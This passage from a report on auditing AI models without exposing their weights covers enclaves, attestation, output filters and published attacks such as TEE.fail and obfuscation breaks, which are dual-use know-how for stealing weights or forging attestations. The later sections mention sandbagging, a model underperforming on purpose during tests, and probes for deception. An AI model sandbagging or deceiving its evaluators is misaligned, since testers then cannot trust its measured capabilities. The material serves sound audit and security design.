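Newer methods are designed to get more information from text alone. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model from its one-token answers when an everyday question is repeated many times. A provider would find it hard to recognise such a question as a test. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give, rather than a shift across all the answers. The company reports that this detects occasional swaps with few queries. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test by Gao and colleagues on unofficial resellers of well-known models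 and found mismatches. It also warned that passing the test, which covers only the answers the tester has collected, doesn't certify a service.

A tester also has no public copy of a confidential model to use for comparison. Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier answers from the same service, which can reveal a change over time. A tester could also collect answers during a visit to the owner's premises, or through the account set up for the test, and compare them with answers from ordinary customer accounts that the owner can't link to the tester. If a ship's controller always gives the same commands for the same inputs, the tester can replay recorded inputs, as with a sealed FMU, and a single clearly different command reveals a swap.

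Even a perfect match lasts only until the owner next updates the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that those conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

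## Encrypted containers: how they work and what they cost

Comparing a remote service's answers with known ones can suggest that the owner has swapped the model. An enclave can provide stronger evidence, because its hardware signs a statement of what is running. An enclave can also let someone other than the owner host the model without being able to read it.

Without an enclave, encrypting a container does little to protect the weights from the tester. A container image is a file that packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so that it runs the same way on any machine. Even if the owner encrypts an image containing the weights, the tester's machine has to decrypt it to run the model, which exposes the weights.

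Confidential containers keep the weights in an encrypted file, separate from the program that runs them. The container image holds only a loader, a program that can run many different models. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the loader normally isn't secret, and it must not contain any of the owner's secrets, because anyone who takes the image apart could recover them. The host runs the loader in an enclave, which today is often a whole virtual machine with encrypted memory, and only that enclave can get the key to the weights.

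### From encrypted weights to a test result

A test in an encrypted container goes roughly as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the weights, along with the architecture if that is secret too. The encrypted file can sit on the host's own disk.
2. The owner and the tester inspect the loader's source code. Each works out the measurement, a short code that the hardware should report for this software.
3. The host starts the enclave. The processor creates a new key for the enclave's memory and destroys it when the enclave stops.
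4. Each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it. Together, these hashes form the actual measurement.
5. The enclave generates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs an attestation that contains the measurement, the public key and a random number just supplied by the owner.
6. The owner's key service checks the attestation. If everything matches, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
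7. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads the model.
8. The tester makes the same checks and sends in its encrypted questions. Only the agreed results come out.

A simplified measurement shows how the hardware can detect a change in any layer. Suppose the firmware, operating system and loader have the codes 12, 45 and 30. Starting from zero, the processor multiplies the running value by 10, adds the next code and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. It gets 12, then 68, then 31. If the host changes the operating system's code to 46, the processor gets 12, 69 and 41, and the final value no longer matches the approved 31. Real systems use hash functions, which make it practically impossible to find different software that gives the same result.

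*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists three things to check before sending any data. The signature must lead back to the chip's manufacturer, or the host could have made up the attestation. The measurement must match the expected value, because a genuine chip can also run a program that steals weights. The random number must be the one just sent, or the host could be replaying an old attestation. The attestation also contains a public key, which ensures that only the enclave the owner has checked can decrypt the reply.

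Large models also need GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory. NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode for them since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that the GPU can't read the processor's protected memory directly in this mode. Instead, the processor encrypts the data and copies it to a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU, but the hardware blocks the host from accessing them. Data also travels unencrypted over the links between Hopper GPUs, though NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links.

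The enclave can also sign each output before releasing it, so that any change made on the way to the reader would be detectable. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design that does this.

### Where the owner keeps the key

Whoever controls the key service can decrypt the model without an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it. A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, and some of these services can already check attestations. But an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can change the rule on who gets the key, and the cloud company could bypass the rule. The owner can run the service on its own machine, but has to write the attestation checks itself, and a mistake in them could expose the key. The third option is to run the service inside the enclave, so that the key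 never leaves protected memory. RAND's recommendations effectively require this for the models most worth stealing.

Running the key service on the owner's machine suits an occasional test, because the owner can keep the service offline until the agreed day, log every request and disconnect it afterwards. Disconnecting the service doesn't stop an enclave that already has the key, so the loader should also shut itself down after a fixed time.

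The owner must also withdraw old approvals. Suppose someone finds a bug in an approved loader that lets the host read the enclave's memory. The owner issues a corrected version, but the host can still start the old one, and the hardware will correctly report the old version's measurement. If the key service still accepts that measurement, it will release the key to the old loader, and the host can use the bug to read the key from memory.

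The key service can also enforce a lifetime limit on queries. An enclave can't do this alone if restarting it resets its count. If the loader stops after 1,000 queries and the service releases the key only ten times, the tester gets at most 10,000 answers.

### What each side still has to trust

Both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer, which puts secret numbers into each chip and issues certificates for the matching public keys. Anyone who obtained those secrets could sign a false attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that a dishonest cloud company would need the manufacturer's help to break the protection, and that it is unlikely to get that help if the two have little reason to collude. This argument assumes that the hardware works as intended, but researchers have broken into enclaves without the manufacturer's help.

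The processor's lowest layers of software are closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild them to see whether they match published code. The attestation does include their security versions, and a key service can refuse outdated ones. GPUs add further hidden parts. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) notes that NVIDIA's confidential mode is easy to switch on and doesn't require users to change their programs, but that it depends on proprietary components and undocumented functions.

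The parties can inspect the software above those layers, but reading the source code isn't enough, because whoever compiles it could add a few lines that send out the weights or the questions. A reproducible build guards against this, because the same source always produces exactly the same file. Each party can build its own copy and compare measurements, and one honest builder with a different result is enough to expose a substitution. Without a reproducible build, the parties have to use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or rely on a program that others have already checked.

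Testing in an enclave is harder when the code is secret too. An owner may not want to reveal how its model runs, and a tester may want to hide how it grades the answers. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code. Software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the owner's hidden code won't pass on the questions, but not that it treats them as it would a customer's. In the 2026 pilot with a Google model, the engineers decided that making all of the model's code fit these rules would take too much work.

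ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers this kind of protection very difficult to use securely and notes a lack of mature software that combines attestation with key delivery. Most testers should therefore probably use an existing platform rather than build their own, although they then need to trust or inspect it.

### TRUCE and Attestable Audits

Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE so that a model's owner and a benchmark's owner can run a test under whichever arrangement they trust, such as an enclave, two-party computation or a trusted third party. Both sides must agree to each test, and the platform publishes the result on a leaderboard. In the enclave version, each side encrypts its material for the enclave, and the benchmark's owner doesn't learn the model's architecture, which two-party computation would reveal.

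In tests on a cloud machine with one H100, Llama2-7B took 0.0535 seconds per test item in the enclave and 0.0530 seconds outside it, a difference of about 1%. BERT-Base, a much smaller language model, took 18% longer in the enclave, but that was still less than two thousandths of a second per item. At the measured speed, the full Llama test of 5,153 items would take under five minutes in the enclave, compared with about 17.6 hours by two-party computation. Each figure is an average of only ten samples, so the 1% difference could easily be 0% or 3%, but the advantage over two-party computation is far too large to be chance.

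TRUCE gives the parties a score, while Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, also want customers to be able to check that they are using the model that earned it. Their method has three stages:

1. If the model is too big for the test enclave, another enclave first compresses it. That enclave signs the hashes of the original and the compressed version.
2. The owner loads the encrypted model into the test enclave, and the tester loads the encrypted questions and grading program. The program returns a single score. The enclave signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and posts it in a public log.
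3. When a customer later uses the model, a third enclave compares the model's hash with the log and refuses to run if they differ. With each answer, the customer gets a signed statement of which model produced it and what score that model received.

This is much stronger evidence against swapping than statistical tests can provide, but only if the owner also serves its customers from enclaves. If the owner uses ordinary machines for them, the log proves that somebody tested a certain model, but customers still can't tell whether they are using that model.

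Schnabl and colleagues tried the method with Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-weight model, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves. Their set-up had to run the model without a GPU and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. The missing GPU explains most of the gap, because four processor cores without an enclave produced only 2.04 tokens per second. The enclave therefore slowed the model by about 10%. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for processors without the enclave.

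To save memory, the researchers stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The 4-bit model in the enclave answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the GPU. The researchers attribute the gap to the lower precision and a smaller context, the amount of text the model can take in at once. A tester who used this enclave would have underrated the original model by 7.5 percentage points. The signed link between the two versions proves that one came from the other but doesn't guarantee that they perform equally well.

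The prototype also required a lot of trust in Amazon, which provides both the enclave technology and the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can later choose which maker's signature to trust. This would make the score more credible but put the model and the questions at greater risk, because breaking any one enclave would expose them.

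### Inspecting a model without taking its weights

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes an instrumentation interface between the tester and the model, for testers who need to look inside the model as well as see a score. The interface provides selected internal signals without revealing the raw weights, and a filter controls what leaves the enclave. The paper describes three ways to set up the system, each dividing trust differently, because owners may not all accept the same one.

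Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has published a design of this kind. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list what it would let an auditor do:

- record the model's activations;
- change them and watch how the answers change;
- see which of the model's specialised sub-networks, called experts, handle an input;
- calculate how much each part of the input affects the output.

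The filter has to stop a dishonest tester from disguising weights as results. One way to do this is shown by a filter Google documents for monitoring data. Operators must declare the name of each measurement in advance and tightly limit its possible values, and the filter removes everything else. Suppose a tester uses a probe to look for signs of deception in answers to 1,000 prompts. If the only permitted output is a whole number from 0 to 255 for each prompt, each number carries at most 8 bits, so the whole result carries at most 1,000 bytes, whatever the tester does inside the enclave.

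The same reasoning gives the minimum time a thief would need to get the weights out. A model with N weights of b bits each takes at least N × b / C seconds to pass through a channel limited to C bits per second. Pour Demain's test used GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights. At 8 bits each, the format *vLLM-Lens* lists for the closely related GLM 5, they take up about 744 gigabytes, or 5.95 trillion bits. If the filter lets out one kilobyte (8,000 bits) per second, the transfer takes 744 million seconds, or almost 24 years. The table compares this with two smaller models.

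| Output limit | GLM-5.1, 8-bit weights (744 GB) | Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit weights (16 GB) | DNV's wind-turbine network, 32-bit weights (4.7 kB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte per second | 23.6 years | 185 days | 5 seconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | 8.6 days | 4.4 hours | less than 0.01 seconds |
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.1 hours | 2.7 minutes | less than 0.001 seconds |

An output limit can therefore protect a very large model, but it is nearly useless for a small model such as a ship's controller, so the owner of a small model has to rely on inspecting the tester's code. For a large model, limiting the total output is simpler than limiting its speed. A limit of 100 megabytes for the whole project equals about 0.013% of the size of GLM-5.1's weights, however long the project lasts.

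These times are lower bounds only if the thief wants every weight in full and the filter counts everything the tester can observe. The length of an encrypted reply, the wording of an error message or the delay before an answer can also carry information. A thief might round the weights to 4 bits, which would halve the time, or train a copy on the answers, which would need much less data. Several testers working together could combine their allowances.

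Honest testers may find a strict export limit hard to work with. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every token. At 16 bits each, that is about 262 kilobytes per token, so exporting the activations for a 1,000-token text at one kilobyte per second would take three days. Analysing them inside the enclave and exporting only the conclusions is much faster, but the tester then can't explore the raw data at leisure and may need the owner's approval for each new analysis.

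The limit protects the tester's questions much less than it protects the owner's weights. A benchmark of 18,000 questions of 200 characters each takes up 3.6 megabytes, so hidden code could send it to the owner in an hour at one kilobyte per second. The tester should therefore insist that the owner receive at most the final score from the enclave.

According to the 2026 proposal, the enclave technology is ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the instrumentation. Calling the technology ready seems optimistic given ANSSI's warning, at least for organisations without specialist staff. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

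### What the protection costs in speed

Early measurements suggested that enclaves slow language models only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured throughput losses of under 10% in CPU enclaves and 4 to 8% on H100 GPUs. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports an overhead below 7% for most typical queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports an added delay of just under 1% for Qwen-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

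The container's protection slows communication between the processor and the GPU but hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. The overhead is therefore smaller for long inputs and large models, because the GPU does more arithmetic each time the two communicate.

The slowdown is harder to ignore on newer hardware. Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, a company that runs models in enclaves for its customers, tested Blackwell B300 GPUs and found that the added time per token depended heavily on the software. It could be as low as 1% with software adapted to the confidential mode. With vLLM, a popular program that was not adapted, it was about 30% when the GPU was handling many requests and more than 100% when there were few. An automated test can stay near 30% by sending many questions at once. An auditor who chats with the model one message at a time will see the slowdown of more than 100%, though the answers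 may still appear faster than anyone can read them.

Much of the slowdown has been traced to the instructions that start GPU operations. The processor sends a separate instruction for each operation, and on the B300 this took 26 microseconds with the protection and 7.4 without. If a model needs 500 operations and 30 milliseconds of arithmetic for each token, and the GPU has to wait for every instruction, the extra 18.6 microseconds per operation add 9.3 milliseconds per token, or 31% of the arithmetic time. Programs can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of operations once and replaying it with a single instruction.

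Another delay occurs when the GPU returns a finished token. Normally the processor can prepare the next step while the token is on its way, but in confidential mode it may have to wait for the token to arrive. The adapted programs wait in a separate thread, so the main thread can keep working.

The company Phala also measured the B300. Models that use all their weights for every token lost 13 to 22% of their speed, and models divided into experts lost up to 25%. With the same version of vLLM, the loss was about 10% on a slower GPU and 26% on the B300, because faster chips speed up the arithmetic but not the protected connection. Phala's paper *The Serialized Bridge* reports that software changes reduced the loss to below 10%. Both companies sell confidential computing, so they have little reason to exaggerate the slowdown. But Verma and Drean generally made one run per setting, so small differences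 between their figures mean little.

Interpretability tools, which record or change a model's activations, can't easily use the recording trick. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1 in an enclave with eight H200 GPUs and attached vLLM-Lens, a tool from the AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who report the results for Tinfoil, whose platform Pour Demain used, give an overhead of 33 to 38%. The tool copies activations with small pieces of code that run between the model's layers. A replayed recording would skip this code, so the processor has to issue every instruction separately. Their breakdown shows how much this matters:

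| Set-up | Without protection | With protection | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM with separate instructions | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM with separate instructions and vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The breakdown lists GLM-5.1's overheads separately, as 6.7% with recorded instructions and 33.4% with the tool. In the table's timings, giving up the recording slowed the model far more than the enclave did. It made the unprotected model about three and a half times slower, and the enclave then added about 0.6 seconds. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect to recover some of this time by sending separate instructions only for the layers the tester wants to inspect. The test shows that an auditor can use such a tool on a very large model in an enclave, but only for some kinds of inspection, because vLLM-Lens works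 mainly with the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

The slowdown is somewhat larger when testers train a model further, which the AI Security Institute found useful against sandbagging. Verma and Drean measured an 18 to 21% loss of throughput when they trained all of a model's weights, and a 30 to 32% loss when they used LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. At a 32% loss, a ten-hour training run takes almost 15 hours.

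Starting the enclave also adds some time. On the B300, Phala took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a model with about 120 billion weights, using the standard software. According to NVIDIA, attestation is typically a one-time step at startup that does not delay later queries.

A permanent 30% loss would matter to a company that serves millions of customers, but a tester might only have to rent the machines for an extra afternoon. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements, code review and coordination between the organisations now delay such tests more than the computing does.

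## Attack experiments on protected copies outside the owner's control

A tester who hosts a protected model controls the machine and can work on it undisturbed for weeks. Security researchers with the same access have attacked systems ranging from ordinary phone apps to the newest server enclaves.

### Models in phone apps

Phone apps are the largest test of protection without special hardware, because every user has a copy of the app and controls the phone that runs it. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found trained models in 1,468 of them, for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. The models in 602 of these apps (41%) were unencrypted, so anyone who downloaded the app could copy them.

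The other 866 apps encrypted their models, but a phone has to decrypt a model to run it. The researchers examined 82 of these apps and got the model running in 29. In 18 of the 29, or 62% (the paper gives 66%), they could read the decrypted model from the phone's memory. Because suppliers often sell the same model to many developers, these 18 cases affected 347 apps. The researchers got past extra encryption in two apps, one that encrypted its models twice and another that encrypted the format of its model's inputs.

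The 62% isn't a reliable estimate for all apps, because the researchers favoured widely used models and couldn't get the models in most of the 82 apps to run. But they deliberately used simple methods, and the 11 failures came from the limits of their tool. A skilled attacker would probably do better and has good reason to try, since one supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline. Sun and colleagues warned 12 companies and heard back from five. One was waiting for hardware that could protect its models, and another had found no way to make stolen models harder to reuse.

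Some developers remove the descriptive text from a model or convert it into program code. According to Sun and colleagues, this makes the model harder to understand but doesn't stop a thief from using it. Other researchers have since built decompilers that recover a network's layers, connections and weights from compiled programs. Networks are well suited to decompiling because they repeat a few types of layer many times, and the program has to contain all the weights.

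A tester with a compiled FMU has as much control over it as a phone's owner has over an app. If the FMU stores its network in a separate, unencrypted file, copying the model is as easy as it was in the 602 unprotected apps. Hand-written control logic may be harder to understand because it is less regular than a network.

### Protecting only part of a model

An enclave can keep the host from accessing the decrypted model. But most enclaves on phones and personal computers can't use the graphics processor, and running a whole network in one can take up to 50 times as long. Some designers therefore put only part of the model in the enclave and hope the rest is of little use by itself.

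Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested five such designs. One hid the last layer, one the first four layers, one the largest 1% of the weights and one a random 20% of the layers. The fifth design hid the non-linear steps and scrambled the other layers. The attacker filled the gaps using a public model, then trained the result on a small number of the real model's answers. The copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those made from answers alone, compared with 4.24 times when the model had no protection. The designs therefore left the attacker with roughly 85 to 90% of the advantage of seeing the whole model.

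Companies often start from a public model and train it further on private data, which changes weights throughout the model, so no small part contains everything secret. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their design, TEESlice, which leaves the public model unchanged and confines the private training to small added parts. Only those parts need the enclave. TEESlice matched the security of protecting the whole model and needed about a tenth of the computing of the earlier designs. However, an owner has to build the model this way from the start, so the method can't protect a model that is already finished.

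### Scrambled weights

Another approach is to scramble the weights, send them to the graphics processor for the heavy multiplication, and have the enclave correct the results. The correction has to take much less computation than the multiplication, or the enclave might as well do all the work itself. This requires simple scrambling, which tends to leave patterns.

Suppose a public model has the weight columns (3, 4) and (5, −1), and private training changes them to (3.1, 4.2) and (4.8, −1.1). The enclave doubles the first column, triples the second and swaps them, so the host sees (14.4, −3.3) and (6.2, 8.4). The column (6.2, 8.4) still points in almost the same direction as (3, 4), so the attacker can tell which scrambled column came from which public one.

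Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, used this weakness to defeat five schemes. Their copies performed 1.67 times as well as copies made from answers alone, compared with 1.70 times when the model had no protection. They then proposed ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret column to each column to change its direction. They argued that undoing this would be as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that much of modern cryptography relies on.

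*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this argument ran in the wrong direction. A proof would have to show that anyone who can undo ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors. ArrowCloak's designers had only rewritten their own problem in a similar form, which does not establish how hard it is.

Liu and colleagues also broke the scheme in practice. Every scrambled column contains some multiple of the same secret column, which leaves a pattern an attacker can detect and remove. Across six combinations of model and task, they matched between 99.92% and 100% of the scrambled columns to the public ones without querying the model. Their copies of the classification models gave the same answers as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs.

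Adding more secret columns weakened the attack. On a task with two possible answers, a copy of BERT-base agreed with the original 95.5% of the time when the scheme used 64 secret columns. With 512, agreement fell to 48.1%, no better than guessing. But BERT-base's square layers are only 768 numbers wide, and correcting for 512 secret columns takes about a third more multiplication than computing such a layer directly, so the enclave would gain nothing from using the graphics processor.

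*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scheme that masks every weight. On average, a model took 1.49 times as long to run with it, compared with 112 times as long entirely inside an enclave. This scheme was also defeated within a year. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented one general attack that defeated LoRO, ArrowCloak and an earlier scheme called TSQP. Such schemes usually change the scrambling periodically to keep an attacker from learning more about it over time. But each change gives the attacker another version of the same weights, and the attack compares these versions.

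Reusing random numbers to save time can be just as dangerous. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on a system that draws its noise from a fixed, precomputed set. The attack recovers all the model's weights, layer by layer.

Zhou and colleagues offer a stronger scheme, but they tested it only against their existing attack and don't claim that it is secure in general. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the same dilemma across the field, where the fast schemes are insecure and the secure ones are slow because they use the enclave so often. It also proposes a new scheme. Attacks broke the earlier schemes so quickly that an owner should be reluctant to trust any such scheme with a valuable model.

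Most of these attacks require the public model from which the secret one was trained. An owner who trained a model from scratch is therefore less exposed, but should not rely on that as the only defence. The experiments also used fairly small models, and the largest that Zhou and colleagues tested had 1.54 billion weights. They excluded graphics processors with a confidential mode. A tester with such hardware can run the whole model inside a protected environment, which makes scrambling unnecessary.

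### Physical attacks on enclaves

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an enclave as a way for one party to run a chip while another secures it. Three attacks made public in 2025 let anyone who can physically open the server defeat that separation. All three used an interposer, a device placed between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Processors affected | Reported cost and time | Result |
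|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel third-generation Xeon | Under $1,000, under 45 minutes | Forged attestations |
| Battering RAM | Intel third-generation Xeon; AMD server processors | About $50 for the interposer | On Intel, reading and changing an enclave's memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Under $1,000, about 15 minutes | Forged attestations on Intel, and secret keys taken from Intel and AMD enclaves |

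The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer whose company uses enclaves. They presumably exclude the time spent building the equipment and learning to use it.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built the equipment for the attack cheaply, using second-hand parts and ordinary soldering tools, and that a hobbyist could do the same. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The team concludes that the attack affects nearly all commercially available server enclaves.

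The weakness is that these processors always encrypt the same value in the same memory location to the same result. Suppose one location in a ship's computer only ever holds "turn" or "hold course", which are encrypted as K7 and Q2. An observer without the key can't decrypt either, but can see when the value changes and may work out which command each stands for by watching what the ship does.

Older enclaves on personal computers used stronger encryption, but for only 512 megabytes of memory. Their makers later gave up some of that protection to cover as much as a terabyte. Large language models need far more than 512 megabytes, so most of them can't use the older design.

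Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update. An attacker with such a key can sign a false attestation for any program on any computer, which would defeat the exchange that unlocks an encrypted container. The owner's key service would receive a valid signature, the approved measurement and the right random number, so it would send the decryption key to an ordinary program that could save the weights to disk.

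The attack also got around NVIDIA's confidential mode without breaking a graphics processor. The team presented an attestation from a graphics processor in another computer as if it came from their own, and ran their programs with no protection. An owner who hosts the enclave could use the same trick against a tester, by forging an attestation for one program and running another that copies the tester's questions.

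### The makers' replies

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats an earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are outside what its enclaves were designed to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. The forum post adds that Intel can't repair the memory encryption with an update, so existing hardware will remain vulnerable.

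In a separate notice about WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) recommends an optional mode that checks whether anyone has altered the memory. Fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have this mode. It gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which interfere with memory, but Intel doesn't offer it as a remedy for attacks that only observe memory. Intel also tells anyone who relies on an enclave to find out how well the machine is physically protected.

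NVIDIA set a more ambitious goal for its H100. Its security document covers "basic physical attacks", excluding only "sophisticated" ones, and says that interposers on memory and on the connection to the graphics processor should not reveal data or code. NVIDIA encrypts repeated messages on that connection differently each time, so an observer can't recognise them. But the H100 relies on Intel or AMD to protect the main memory, and TEE.fail showed that a hobbyist can attack that protection. The H100's own memory sits in the same package as the chip, which should make it much harder to tap than a memory module in a socket.

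Outsiders cannot easily check the rest of NVIDIA's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found only one open-source component, and its account of some other parts is informed speculation. Its authors reported several security weaknesses to NVIDIA.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud company's data centre, where guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the servers, but much less so when the tester hosts the container. The tester can then open the machine in private and try again after a mistake, and $1,000 is a small price for a valuable model. For models whose theft would be most dangerous, RAND's recommendations, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, call for enclaves that protect against physical attacks. An ordinary server in the tester's building doesn't meet that standard today.

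The owner also can't tell from an ordinary Intel attestation where the machine is. According to the forum post, anyone can download the startup software Google uses for its protected virtual machines, run it on a suitable computer at home, and get an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre. A contract that requires the tester to use a certain cloud therefore isn't enough unless the owner can check that the tester complies.

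### Software faults and side channels

Other attacks on enclaves don't require physical access to the hardware. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's current enclaves using only software. In 2024, TDXdown and Heckler hit Intel's enclaves, and HyperTheft extracted a model's weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google reported a flaw that let an attacker load malicious microcode, the lowest level of a processor's instructions, onto AMD chips.

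Makers can usually fix such faults with updates, and the owner's key service can require those updates. But if someone copies the model after a fault is discovered and before it is fixed, the update can't undo the copying.

In November 2026, several faults became known in services that run models in enclaves to keep customers' questions private. Miller (2026) reviews three companies in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, and nobody broke the chips in any of these cases.

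- **Phala.** A security researcher planted fake secrets in questions to AI services and watched for anyone who tried to use them. This revealed a breach or misuse of data, and OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many services, cut off three of them, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server was running in a developers' mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. The attacker had also got in through a monitoring system outside the enclave.
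- **NEAR AI.** Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code through a flaw in SGLang, a program for running models. NEAR AI had never set a password on its administrative functions, and a second bug let an outside request reach them.
- **Venice.** The key used to encrypt answers travelled outside the encrypted part of each message. Someone inside Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could have substituted another key and read the answers. Miller reports this as a flaw that a researcher found, not as a known attack.

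These services were protecting customers' questions, but similar mistakes in a test could expose the tester's questions or the owner's weights. The NEAR AI case is the most worrying for an owner because the vulnerable program was inside the enclave, and even a correct attestation doesn't protect against a vulnerability in the approved program.

Public code doesn't guarantee that somebody will find a flaw in time. Volunteers had noted in August that NEAR AI's administrative functions required no password, but missed the two flaws the attacker used. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed the problem at Venice since March. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 review of a component that all three services use. An owner and a tester who plan to use an existing platform should therefore pay for an audit of the exact version and settings they will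 run, including the systems around the enclave.

### How defenders respond

Defenders of enclaves argue that the hardware should be only one layer of protection. A large data centre adds guards, fingerprint or face checks and constant surveillance, so an attacker would have to smuggle in equipment and attach it to the right server without anyone noticing. Cloud companies would also lose far more by driving away customers than they could gain by stealing one model. These defences are strong against outsiders but weaker against a corrupt employee, since the attack itself may take only 15 minutes.

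The owner still needs evidence that the machine is in such a place. Amazon and Microsoft sign statements that an enclave is running in their clouds. Intel has designed a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets any operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. According to the forum post, Intel had not yet released the tools for it, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's enclaves. The Proof of Cloud project instead has human witnesses confirm that a given machine is under a given provider's control. Checking every processor by hand would be slow for a large network, but a test may need only one server.

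Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter measure in which the owner accepts only named processors known to be in a secure place. This is easy and effective for a single test. The owner's key service would reject an attestation made with a key stolen from any other processor. The owner could arrange this when the tester rents the machine, before sending any encrypted weights.

A tester who insists on keeping the machine could accept a sealed case, cameras or visits by the owner's staff. These measures may deter an attack or reveal it afterwards, but they can't recover a stolen model. Hardware that destroys its own secrets when someone probes it would be better. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research programme, is working on chips that regenerate their key from tiny irregularities in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing tends to destroy these irregularities. The forum post's author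 expects such hardware to take years.

A neutral host is easier to arrange. If a data centre owned by neither side runs the container, the tester never gets near the memory modules, and the owner can't forge an attestation to steal the questions. Both sides then have to trust the host's staff, and they may have to consider which government has power over the host. American authorities can demand records from a cloud company and forbid it to tell the customer, and they issued over 11,000 such demands in 2023. The forum post's author speculates that orders to both the cloud company and the chipmaker could defeat an enclave completely. An owner giving a model to a government tester may therefore prefer a host outside that government's jurisdiction, and the tester may object to a host in the owner's country for the same reason.

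## Case reports of weights shared with partners

An owner who trusts the tester enough can hand over the weights without using an enclave. AI companies have given weights to outside researchers, early customers and a government laboratory, though not always for testing. Of all the arrangements, this one gives the tester the most access and carries the most risk for the owner.

### What the tester gains and the owner gives up

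A tester that has the weights on its own machines can run as many queries as it likes without the owner seeing them. A laboratory that tests a ship's controller could search for collisions without the network delay that makes a proxy slow. The tester can also inspect the model's internals with any tool and retrain the model. Retraining worked best against sandbagging in the AI Security Institute's contest.

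Sharing the weights also makes results easier to repeat. The tester can rerun a surprising test on the same file a year later, whereas a remote service may have changed by then. Small differences in GPU arithmetic may still change some answers.

Meta made a similar case for sharing its LLaMA language models in 2023. In a blog post quoted in *Meta's Powerful AI Language Model Has Leaked Online* (Vincent, 2023), the company argued that restricted access kept researchers from understanding how and why such models work, and so held back efforts to deal with bias, toxicity and misinformation.

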